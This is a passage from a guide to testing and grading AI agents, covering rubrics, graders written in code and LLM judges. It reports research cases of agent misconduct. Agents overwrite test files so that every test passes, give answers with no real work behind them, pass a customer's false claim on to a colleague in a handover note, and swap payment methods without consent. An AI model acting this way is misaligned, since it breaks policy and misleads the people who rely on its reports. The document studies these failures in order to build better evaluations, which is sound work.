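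Several agent frameworks include stand-ins of this kind. Pydantic's *Testing*, a guide to the company's Python framework for agents, recommends using them to avoid the cost, delay and variability of real model calls. Temporal, which makes software for running workflows, supplies a fake model whose scripted replies can include tool calls. The fake model restarts its script when it reaches the end, so a test that uses it should also count the calls. Otherwise, the test may miss a harness that calls the model too often.

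A scripted test can't show whether the real model would recognise chest pain as an emergency, so the developer has to run the whole agent and record what it does. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this with OpenTelemetry, a widely used framework for recording what software does. Each turn of a conversation produces one trace, with a separate entry for each significant step, such as a call to the model or a tool. The test then makes assertions about these entries.

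In the next example, an agent has to find out whether a company's invoices were approved, but the developer has removed the register of approvals from its folder:

```
test "the agent asks for the missing register":
    files = audit_folder without "approvals.xlsx"
    repeat 5 times:
        trace = record(run_agent(real_model, files))
        assert trace contains request_document("approvals.xlsx")
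        assert trace does not contain submit_report
```

The last line is necessary because an agent could ask for the register and then submit a report without it. The test repeats the run because a live model may ask on one run and guess on the next. The agent can open the other files in any order, since the test checks only that it asked for the register and submitted no report.

Code can easily check an escalation if the agent escalates by calling a tool. Refusals are harder to check because they are often only a sentence in the reply. A developer can give the agent a `decline_request` tool that takes a reason from a fixed list, so that code can check both the refusal and the reason. Without this tool, an LLM judge has to read the reply.

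Huo and colleagues point out that general test tools such as PyTest have no built-in assertions about an agent's steps. Developers have to write their own or use ones from an agent framework. Pydantic's framework, for example, can capture the messages from a run so that a test can check which tools the agent called and what values it passed to them.

Both kinds of test are worth having for important branches. If the clinic's scripted test passes but its live test fails, the developer should look first at the model and its instructions.

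### An audit of invoice approvals

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every invoice above $10,000 before payment. A clerk compares each invoice with a register of approvals before the company pays it. An agent has to test whether this control worked in March and list the exceptions, meaning the invoices that the company paid without a valid approval.

Code can grade the list by repeating the clerk's comparison. Auditors call this reperformance. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) defines it in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, as independently carrying out procedures or controls that company personnel originally performed. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control, reperformance ordinarily gives more evidence than asking staff, watching them work or inspecting documents.

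The ledger and the register, joined by invoice number, contain six invoices:

| Invoice | Amount | Paid | Approved | Exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | $9,800 | 3 March | – | No, below the limit |
| 1042 | $12,400 | 5 March | 4 March | No |
| 1043 | $10,000 | 6 March | – | No, at the limit but not above it |
| 1044 | $18,250 | 9 March | – | Yes, no approval |
| 1045 | $31,000 | 10 March | 12 March | Yes, approved after payment |
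| 1046 | $22,700 | 12 March | 10 March | No |

The code works out the last column for itself and compares the result with the agent's report:

```
expected = empty set
for invoice in ledger:
    if invoice.amount > 10000:
        approval = register.find(invoice.number)
        if approval is missing or approval.date > invoice.paid_date:
            add invoice.number to expected

reported = invoice numbers in the report's table of exceptions

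assert expected - reported is empty     # exceptions the agent missed
assert reported - expected is empty     # false alarms
```

Suppose the agent reports 1043 and 1044 as exceptions, but the expected exceptions are 1044 and 1045. Both assertions fail because the agent missed 1045 and wrongly reported 1043. The developer can guess from this that the agent read "above" as "at or above" and didn't compare the dates. A check on only the number of exceptions would have passed, because both lists contain two.

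Comparing by invoice number can also go wrong. One file may store "01044" and another "1044", and two suppliers may use the same number, so the code may need to put the numbers in a consistent format and match on the supplier as well.

Code can check every invoice as easily as a sample. *AS 1105* lists effective automation as one situation in which an auditor might test all the items. But the code and the agent both rely on the same ledger export. If the company's export leaves out an invoice, their results will match but both be wrong. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces, or the controls over it. Code can do part of this by comparing the export's total with the general ledger balance.

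The rule in the code can also be wrong. If the $10,000 limit applies before tax and the ledger records amounts after tax, the code will fail an agent that applied the limit correctly. An auditor should therefore work through a few invoices by hand before anyone relies on the check. The code would also miss a supplier who split one job into two invoices of $9,900 to avoid the limit, unless someone had thought of that case and a developer had added a rule for it.

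Code cannot check some parts of the report. Suppose the agent had found 1045 and explained, "The manager was on leave and approved the invoice on her return." Code can confirm that the explanation exists and its dates match the register. To judge whether the explanation is adequate, a reviewer has to ask whether a deputy could have approved the invoice and why the clerk let the payment through.

The PCAOB also requires auditors to determine whether the person who performs a control has the necessary authority and competence. Code can check authority by looking up the person's name in a list of authorised staff, but it can't judge competence.

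A correct list of exceptions also doesn't settle what the report should conclude. Under *AS 2201*, a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails. The severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. An agent could therefore list invoices 1044 and 1045 correctly but wrongly conclude that the weakness is minor because both turned out to be genuine.

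### Turning an expert rubric into code

The rule about approvals was already precise enough to program, but most criteria that experts write are not. Zhou and colleagues developed a procedure for converting them into checks that code can decide. They wanted to avoid LLM judges because models change quickly, and a new judge's scores might not be comparable with earlier scores.

For each task, a language model drafted a rubric. Experts then removed vague criteria and added missing requirements. A coding agent translated the rubric into code and looked for mismatches between the two, and experts inspected the logic item by item. If code couldn't reliably check a criterion, the experts rewrote it as something observable. For instance, "The slide looks tidy" might become "no text box overlaps another". The 100 tasks had 219 checks of whether the files were usable and 2,009 checks of whether the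 work was complete.

Next, experts scored files that agents had produced, ran the code on the same files and compared the two verdicts on each item. They traced the differences to four causes, each with its own remedy. The examples here are illustrations:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The code has an error | It reads "(1,200)", an accountant's minus 1,200, as a positive number | Correct the code |
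| The criterion is ambiguous | "Update the table" could mean its figures or its layout | Rewrite the criterion |
| Experts interpret the standard differently | One accepts a heading in a slightly different font and another doesn't | Agree on the standard |
| There are several valid ways to do the task | The agent put the total above the column instead of below it | Extend the code to accept them |

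The second and third remedies show that a disagreement doesn't always come from an error in the code. Programming a criterion requires the people who wrote it to decide what they meant.

A file that fails any usability check scores zero. Otherwise, each completed requirement earns 1, 3 or 5 points, depending on how long and difficult the work would be for a person. Damage to the user's material subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points, but the total can't fall below zero. Suppose a task has requirements worth 5, 3 and 1 points, and an agent meets the first two but also deletes a footnote, for a penalty of 3. It scores (5 + 3 − 3) / 9, or about 56%.

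Zhou and colleagues repeated the corrections until the code was "sufficiently aligned with expert judgment", but they don't report how much disagreement remained. They also had people do the tasks, and a senior expert checked each person's file and sent it back for revision if it wasn't good enough. Yet on 29% of the tasks, even the best human file scored zero. The expert couldn't check every detail, so some of these files probably did have serious faults, but the code may also have rejected work that the expert was right to accept. A developer who follows this procedure should set aside some deliverables that aren't used in the corrections, and measure false passes and false fails on those.

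### Passing without doing the work

The empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because they left the database unchanged, which is the correct outcome of an impossible request. Zhu and colleagues report that they passed 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, lower than an agent that did nothing. Several newer models also scored below 38%. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tested 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o3 20%.

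Zhu and colleagues also found a few tasks where the grader only searched the reply for certain text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. Before relying on a test suite, a developer should run it on one agent that does nothing and another that returns everything it can find, and check that both fail every task. For a request to change a non-refundable ticket, the test could require a recorded lookup of the booking and an explicit refusal.

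Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) show in *Beyond Task Completion*, using another τ-bench case, that even this may not be enough. A customer falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delayed flight. To pass, the agent had to look up her profile and leave the database unchanged. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which showed a regular membership, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a "Gold member". The run passed, although the note might well have led the colleague to compensate her.

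Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success, meaning that the agent reaches the correct end state but breaks procedure on the way. In another case, a customer wanted the refund for a changed flight put on a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking, although the airline's policy required explicit confirmation. The gift card happened to be the expected payment method, so the database matched the expected state.

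The team used GPT-5 as a judge to look for such violations in the successful runs of three models. It found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of those runs, depending on the model and the type of task. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's own success rate fell from 60% to 44% when runs with violations no longer counted as successes, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 40% to 9%. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. They didn't establish how many violations the judge missed. They also defined violations broadly, including false statements and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions.

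Code can catch some of the forbidden actions. The airline's policy document warns twice that the booking system doesn't enforce the cancellation rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that an agent built on the model Qwen3-235B made extra or incorrect changes in 54 of 100 runs. The researchers had the model translate the policy into 16 rules in code that block forbidden changes. On 33 handwritten test cases, the rules were right on 32. A developer could apply similar rules to a recorded run as assertions. For the gift card, code could check that the customer sent a message between the rejected payment and the new one, though a judge would still have to decide whether the message gave consent. *AppSci-Bench* has an LLM judge assess compliance with the policy on its airline tasks, but doesn't count the result in the score.

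An agent can also give the right answer without working it out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined 108 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The grading code gave the same verdict every time it was run on the same output, five times in all. But 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 had no traceable computation behind them. An agent could likewise pass the invoice test by copying the exceptions from an old working paper. An assertion that the agent opened the ledger and the register would help, but it wouldn't prove that the agent used them.

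The agent must also be unable to change the checks. Zhu and colleagues found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

### When correct work fails

A grader that compares database states can also fail an agent that did well. In one run that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, then to change it, then to add insurance. GPT-5 refused all three requests, as the policy required, and offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. She accepted, and the run passed only because the simulation ended before the agent could book the flight. The booking would have changed the database, and the grader would have failed the run.

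*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the benchmark's developers changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks in the later τ³-bench, including all seven that the study had independently found to have no uniquely correct answer. They revised the customers' instructions and the expected actions but left the ambiguous policy as it was. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now require opposite answers, with the agent expected to allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other.

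When a check fails, somebody therefore has to find out whether the agent or the check was at fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sets out steps for doing this, in order. The paper gives them to two language models, but a person could also follow them. The reviewer first looks for a clear breach of the written policy, then for a core request from the user that the agent ignored. Either one makes the failure genuine. The reviewer blames the task only if the agent did neither and a fault in the task best explains the result.

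Checks can also go out of date. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks had broken because the sites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. A test that uses a saved copy of its sources avoids this.

### When a real quotation doesn't support the claim

Suppose the Crestview report states that the Pinnacle licence will stay exclusive after the sale, and quotes the contract: "Pinnacle grants the Company an exclusive licence." Those words are in the file, so the quotation check passes. But another clause ends the exclusivity when the Company changes owners, so the claim is false.

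Code can still make this easier to catch by rejecting invented quotations and giving a judge or a lawyer the full clause around each real one, together with every other clause that mentions a change of control. It can check more when the records are structured. In the gift card case, the agent also told the customer that a connecting flight left at 5:00 pm, although the flight search had returned 23:00. Code could extract the time from the message and compare it with the record. A contract has no field that records whether a clause supports a legal conclusion, so a person or a model has to read it.

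## How rubrics fail

A rubric can also be wrong. Suppose the lawyer who wrote the Crestview rubric missed the clause that ends the Pinnacle licence's exclusivity, and added the criterion "The report states that the Pinnacle licence remains exclusive after the sale." A correct report will fail this criterion. Every grader will agree on that verdict, so a better grader won't fix the error.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a measuring instrument, like an exam or a questionnaire, which a developer can test before using it. It lists nine ways a rubric can fail, the RubrIc Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). To compile the list, experts criticised 85 rubrics written by people or models. A language model suggested categories from their comments, and the experts revised these over four rounds, until further rubrics revealed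 no new kinds of failure. The examples and repairs below are illustrations.

| Failure | Faulty rubric | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The discharge letter is clear." | "The letter states the dose of each new drug." |
| Ungrounded verification | "The total paid without valid approval is correct." | "The report gives the total paid without valid approval as $49,250." |
| Several conditions in one criterion | "The memo gives the notice period and the earliest exit date." | Write one criterion for the period and one for the date. |
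| Missing criteria | A patient asks about two drugs, but every criterion concerns the first. | Add a criterion about the second drug. |
| Misalignment | "The memo applies English law", although the property is in Scotland. | "The memo applies Scots law." |
| Rigidity | "The audit report lists the exceptions in a four-column table", which the client didn't ask for. | "The audit report lists each exception by invoice number." |
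| Redundancy | "The reply warns of bleeding" and "The reply mentions the risk of bleeding" | Delete one of them. |
| Hackability | "The memo cites at least ten cases." | "The memo cites a case that supports its conclusion on notice." |
| Wrong weights | The file name earns 5 points and finding invoice 1045 earns 1. | Give most of the points to the finding. |

Subjective language, ungrounded verification and bundled conditions make a rubric less reliable, and the other six failures make it less valid.

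Some of these failures are easy to confuse. "The total is correct" fails because the grader doesn't have the right total, not because the wording is subjective. Criteria can also be related without being redundant. "The file opens" and "the file has the required columns" test different things, even though a spreadsheet has to open before anyone can check its columns. RIFT's test for redundancy is to remove one criterion and ask whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. For hackability, the developer asks whether a poor document could easily get full marks.

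Repairing a rubric can also make it depart from what its author meant. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split bundled, physician-written criteria in the HealthBench Professional benchmark and had the same model regrade the same replies. Suppose a 6-point criterion covering three warnings is split into three 2-point criteria, one for each warning. If the original accepted any one warning, the score of a reply with one warning falls from 6 to 2. If the original required all three, the score of a reply with two warnings rises from 0 to 4.

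As this arithmetic predicts, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores in the conversations that had them by about 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the models that answered and graded. Splitting the "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 19 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the fault matters more to a clinic that requires a score of 80% than to one that only wants the best of several models. The developer should ask the physician before splitting a criterion, because the physician may have meant that any one warning is enough, or that two out of three is unsafe.

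### Are the points in the right place?

A rubric can have nine sensible criteria and still give most of its points to the least important ones. To check this, Aich and colleagues use the content validity ratio (CVR), which C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. Each member of a panel votes on whether a criterion is essential to the task. If n of N members vote yes, then

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone votes yes, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. Here is an invented rubric for the reply to the patient with chest pain, with the votes of an invented panel of five clinicians:

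| Criterion | Points | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call emergency services now | 3 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Does not tell him he can wait for an appointment | 2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Gives the correct emergency number | 2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Addresses him by name | 4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Includes the clinic's contact details | 6 | 0 | −1.0 |

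The emergency number, for instance, has a CVR of (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. The first four criteria have a positive CVR, so they count as essential, but they carry only 10 of the 20 points.

Failure score retention (FSR) is the highest score a response can get after failing exactly one essential criterion. If every weight is positive,

FSR = 1 − (smallest weight of an essential criterion / total weight)

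Here the score is 1 − 2/20 = 90%. A reply could get that score by saying, "Call 999 now, or wait for Thursday's appointment if you prefer."

Aich and colleagues also use a rank correlation to compare the order of the weights with the order of the CVRs. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the invented rubric it is −0.81, so criteria with higher CVRs tend to have lower weights.

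If the developer changes the points to 6, 6, 3, 3, 1 and 1, the correlation rises to 0.97 and the essential criteria carry 90% of the points. The reply that offers Thursday's appointment drops to 70%. But FSR falls only to 85%, because a reply that gives the wrong emergency number loses just 3 of the 20 points.

No choice of weights can fix this completely. With four essential criteria, at least one must carry a quarter of the points or less, so FSR can't fall below 75%. If all 57 criteria in Harvey's Crestview rubric were essential, FSR couldn't fall below 98%. The developer therefore needs a rule that fails a document, whatever its score, when a single failure makes it unusable.

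### Finding the faults automatically

Asking specialists to vote on every criterion is expensive, so Aich and colleagues tested whether software could diagnose a rubric's failures. They started with 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional deliverables, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. They copied each rubric eight times and introduced a different one of the first eight failures into each copy, usually by having a model rewrite half of the criteria. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made copies with a quarter of the criteria damaged and copies with three quarters damaged, bringing the total to 720 damaged versions.

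GPT-5.5 then assessed each rubric, producing 17 measures that included the average CVR, the number of criteria and their relevance to the task. When about half of the criteria were damaged, a simple statistical classifier identified the failure from changes in these measures in 75.0% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the task and the rubric and asked to name the failure directly, scored 56.7%. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification.

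This comparison favours the classifier. It was trained on labelled examples and could compare each damaged rubric with the clean original, which a developer with a faulty rubric doesn't have. According to the paper, diagnosis in practice would need typical values from many other rubrics. The 75.0% accuracy is therefore evidence that the failures have different detectable effects, but a developer shouldn't expect the same accuracy on a new rubric.

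When the researchers merged criteria, the rubric's average relevance went up, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. A developer who tries to improve rubrics by selecting for average relevance will therefore end up with bundled criteria.

Wrong weights needed a separate test because changing only the points affected just one of the 17 measures. The researchers compared the weights in the 60 original expert rubrics with the criteria's CVRs. In 12 rubrics, every criterion had the same CVR, so there was no ranking to compare. Of the other 48, 10 had a negative correlation, so they tended to give more points to less essential criteria. The average correlation was only about 0.2.

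The main limit of this finding is that no human experts voted. GPT-5.5 generated five specialist roles for each task, such as a cardiologist and a compliance officer, and cast all their votes. Five roles simulated by one model can easily share a mistake. The 10 "backward" rubrics are therefore ones that conflict with GPT-5.5's judgments of what matters, and their human authors may have been right. Three other models reproduced the fall in CVR for three of the seeded failures, which makes a quirk of GPT-5.5 less likely but doesn't show how human experts would vote.

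Models also disagree about which criteria are faulty. Dixit and Hosseini asked five models to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, using an earlier version of RIFT that listed eight kinds of failure. GPT-5.4 flagged 65% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid. The share of rubrics flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9% across models. For each kind of failure, the average pairwise kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30, although the same models agreed well (0.74 to 0.88) on whether a reply met a criterion. A model can usefully suggest criteria for a specialist to recheck, but its count of faults is unreliable.

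### Rubrics written by models

Many developers also have a model write the rubric to save experts' time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer. They chose difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them.

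Judges then had to pick the better answer. Only the source of the rubric changed:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Human rubrics raised the scores of the seven judges that the researchers compared by 22 to 28 percentage points. The judges were much better at applying a good rubric than at writing one, and generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash scored around 57% however many of its own rubrics it used, when guessing would score 50%. Its score was 75% with two human criteria and 85% with eight.

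In one example, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalises one that asks. A model-written rubric could similarly penalise an audit agent for requesting a missing register of approvals.

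Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the criteria that human annotators wrote. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the annotators' criteria. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", but some may be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out.

*RubricBench* covers mostly chat, coding and science questions, so its 27-point gap may not carry over to deal memos. All seven judges did better with their own rubric than without one, so the results don't support the warning in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that cites them, that generated rubrics may be more harmful than using no rubric.

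Later studies tested newer models in professional fields. For each of 700 questions from health, finance, law and research, *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight models' answers twice, once with an expert's rubric and once with a generated one. The average rank correlation was 0.43 for rubrics by GPT-5.2, 0.41 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.46 for those by the best model the team trained to write rubrics. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) gave a model access to medical sources while it wrote rubrics. These covered 50% of the physicians' requirements on one English benchmark and 32% on a Chinese one.

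A rubric with half of the right criteria can still be useful for some purposes. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra answer 105 health questions, then edit each answer to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. If the rubric tested what physicians cared about, the edited answers should also have met many of the physicians' criteria that the originals had failed. Rubrics by Claude Opus 5 led to a net gain of only 11% of those criteria, and rubrics by two other models led to no significant gain.

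Making the answers worse had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited them to fail every generated criterion, they also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously met. Perhaps both kinds of rubric contain the obvious requirements, which a good answer already meets, but differ on the harder ones. A clinic could therefore use a machine-written rubric to detect when a software update damages its agent's replies, but a perfect score on that rubric is poor evidence that a reply is safe. The edits were also drastic, since they broke every criterion, so the result doesn't show that the rubric would catch a single wrong dose.

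Developers can improve a generated rubric by trying it on real and deliberately bad answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a system that does this in several steps. In one of them, a model writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might overlook, a second model lists what is wrong with it, and any fault that no criterion covers becomes a new criterion. This looks for missing criteria and hackability at the same time. Another step calculates, for each criterion,

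edge = pass rate of a stronger model's answers − pass rate of a weaker model's answers

and removes the criterion if the edge is below −0.10. The resulting rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics 9% better than those of the best competing method.

If the stronger model writes more confidently and leaves out warnings that the weaker one includes, the edge test may delete the criterion that detects this. A specialist should therefore see each criterion before the system removes it.

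Letting a model revise criteria that people wrote is also risky. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that adding short examples to criteria improved agreement between human and model graders, but having a model expand the wording lowered agreement by 15% to 20%. The extra wording probably shifted the meaning or the emphasis.

### Criteria that change once people see the outputs

Expert-written rubrics are also weak because people often don't know what they want until they see the agent's output. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), researchers asked nine software practitioners to write assertions for a simple task where GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted well-known names from tweets. The participants' criteria changed as they graded outputs, which the researchers called criteria drift.

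Participants changed their criteria in two ways. They added criteria when they saw kinds of errors they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later required only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant said of another criterion, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Earlier grades also affected later ones. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent, without believing it was bad.

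The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it couldn't show whether criteria eventually stop changing. The researchers suspected they don't, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and a new model produces new outputs.

In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants again added and refined criteria after seeing outputs, especially criteria about formatting and readability. The paper raises the possibility that they were only reacting to those particular outputs and that their standards hadn't really changed. A lawyer who has just read five badly formatted memos may add three criteria about headings that the next agent's memos don't need.

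*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) refined rubrics using experts' margin comments on documents, then used an LLM judge to compare the results with reference rubrics. The refined rubrics covered more of the reference criteria, but in some fields they also gained excessive or inappropriate ones. Overall agreement with the reference improved in four of six fields.

Graders' standards can also shift between rounds. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and some control ideas appeared in both. If someone rated the control ideas half a point higher the second time, the researchers subtracted half a point from that person's other second-wave ratings. A law firm could do something similar by mixing a few old memos into each new batch without labeling them as old.

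Drift can improve a rubric or weaken it. A clinician who sees a reply recommend aspirin to a patient who is allergic to it, and adds a criterion about allergies, has found a gap in the rubric. But a clinician who relaxes "warns about every interaction" to "warns about most interactions" because the agent keeps missing some has lowered the standard to fit the agent's mistakes.

*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a procedure that makes rubric revisions easier to control. Experts criticise real outputs, and a model matches their comments to the criteria in a baseline rubric. The model keeps or strengthens each criterion and adds a new one only where the comments reveal a gap. The developer should then regrade earlier deliverables, because scores from the old and new rubrics aren't comparable. The developer should also try the new criteria on deliverables set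 aside for testing, as with checks in code.

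## How reliable LLM judges are on single criteria

A good rubric still needs a grader that applies it correctly. When a criterion concerns meaning, that grader is usually an LLM judge.

### One judgment, step by step

To judge a criterion such as "The report recommends obtaining a written waiver from Pinnacle before closing," the software that runs the judge sends the model the agent's task, the finished report and that one criterion. It can leave out how many points the criterion is worth, since that doesn't affect whether the report meets it.

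The prompt that *LexRubric* uses for Chinese legal answers also includes rules for deciding. The judge must return "not met" if the answer covers only some of the requirements, or if finding a match would take several steps of inference. If the criterion only lists examples, the answer doesn't have to include them all. In one of the prompt's worked cases, a user asks what to say at a hearing, and the criterion requires the facts, the type of breach and a list of claims. The answer covers the facts and the breach but omits most of the claims, so the right verdict is "not met".

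The judge returns an explanation and a verdict in a fixed format that code can read. For the waiver, it might be:

```
{
  "explanation": "Section 4 says the deal team 'may wish to speak to
                  Pinnacle'. It does not recommend a written waiver.",
  "criteria_met": false
}
```

Code stores the verdict and the explanation so people can check it, and later adds up the points. If the model's output is unreadable or incomplete, the software should query the model again rather than fill in a verdict. Gandalf, an open-source grader that Dücker and colleagues built for their banking study, leaves such a criterion undecided and retries only that one.

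*LexRubric* words prohibitions as faults, such as giving misleading legal information, so "met" means that the answer has the fault and loses points. Its prompt explains this at length, presumably because a model can easily mistakenly judge whether the answer is good rather than whether it has the fault. A developer can avoid the problem by wording prohibitions as "The report does not claim…", so that "met" is always the desired verdict.

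A judge that scores the whole report from 1 to 10 has to weigh all these questions at once. Its score is also hard to check, because an expert can tell whether the report recommends a waiver but not whether it deserves a 7.

### Research reports and coding runs

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests single verdicts of this kind. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with an agent's output, one criterion and a human label. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843 it is the full record of a coding agent's run, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups labelled every case independently, and the researchers rechecked each case where the groups disagreed. An earlier benchmark, RubricEval, covers only short chat answers and has fewer human labels.

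The researchers tested 18 models. These are some of the balanced accuracies, averaged over four categories of criteria:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge in each column is about as accurate as the human labellers, whose accuracy is the average score of two groups against the final labels. Because those labels were developed from the groups' own work, the comparison favours the humans, and the judges may be closer to human accuracy than the table shows. On coding runs, the two groups scored 94.8 and 86.2, and GPT-5.4 scored higher than the lower-scoring group.

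However, no model came first in both columns, so a developer can't assume that the best judge of research reports is also the best judge of audit files. The researchers had also removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or bundled, or that depended on missing information, so a judge will probably do worse on a rubric that still contains them.

Even in research reports, GPT-5.4 scored only 86.4 when judging logic criteria, which include chains of reasoning and implicit conditions, compared with 95.1 for format criteria. A deal memo has many logic criteria.

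Peng and colleagues examined the judges' mistakes and found that judges often passed answers that met only part of a requirement. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and its treatment of industry diversification. The judge passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Judges also added requirements of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary measure. On the Pinnacle criterion, a judge could pass a report that recommends a waiver but never says when to get it, or fail one that recommends "Pinnacle's signed agreement to give up this right" because it doesn't use the word "waiver".

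Another mistake was to reward generally good behaviour instead of applying the criterion. In a simplified example from the paper, an agent has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys or to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses but cites the rule. The criterion is whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge passes the agent because it kept the key secret.

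### Opening the files or reading the transcript

A research report is plain text, so the judge can read all of it. Bankers also ask for spreadsheets and slides, where a judge may go wrong because it can't see the relevant part of the file. Dücker and colleagues' dataset, BankerVerifierBench, can be used to compare judges that differ in what they can see.

A grader that approved every criterion would be 66.3% accurate on this dataset. One that never wrongly failed a criterion could reach 80% accuracy and still miss 59% of the 831 unmet criteria. The study therefore relies on F1 for the unmet criteria.

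It compares four graders. Gandalf is itself an agent, which opens the files in their original format and can run code on them. Archipelago converts changed files into text and shows the text to a model. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed sequence of steps to find and read files. Autorubric reads only the transcript of the agent's run, including its tool calls, and never opens the finished files. The study also tried all four on OpenClaw, a dataset of personal tasks such as managing a calendar and sending messages. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, the results were:

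| Grader | Wrong verdicts, banking | Cost, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks | Cost, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |
| Autorubric | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |

Each cost covers grading 24 tasks once. On the banking tasks, Gandalf's main advantage over Archipelago was its lower price, since their F1 scores of 0.864 and 0.852 were not significantly different. Gandalf is cheap there because it opens a file once and checks many criteria against it, whereas Autorubric resends the whole transcript for every criterion. Producing the 24 deliverables had cost $14.36, and grading them with Autorubric cost more than five times as much. With GPT-5.4, grading a single task cost $189, and the researchers stopped the test.

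A transcript is enough to judge a criterion when it records what the criterion asks about. Autorubric was wrong on 5.9% of the criteria about constants, because the transcript shows the agent writing the number. It was wrong on 17.0% of the criteria about layout, because no single tool call shows how a finished slide looks. The personal tasks suited Autorubric better because many of their criteria ask whether the agent sent a message or made a booking. Archipelago's converted snapshot often lacked evidence of these actions, and Archipelago wrongly failed about half of the criteria that the agents had met.

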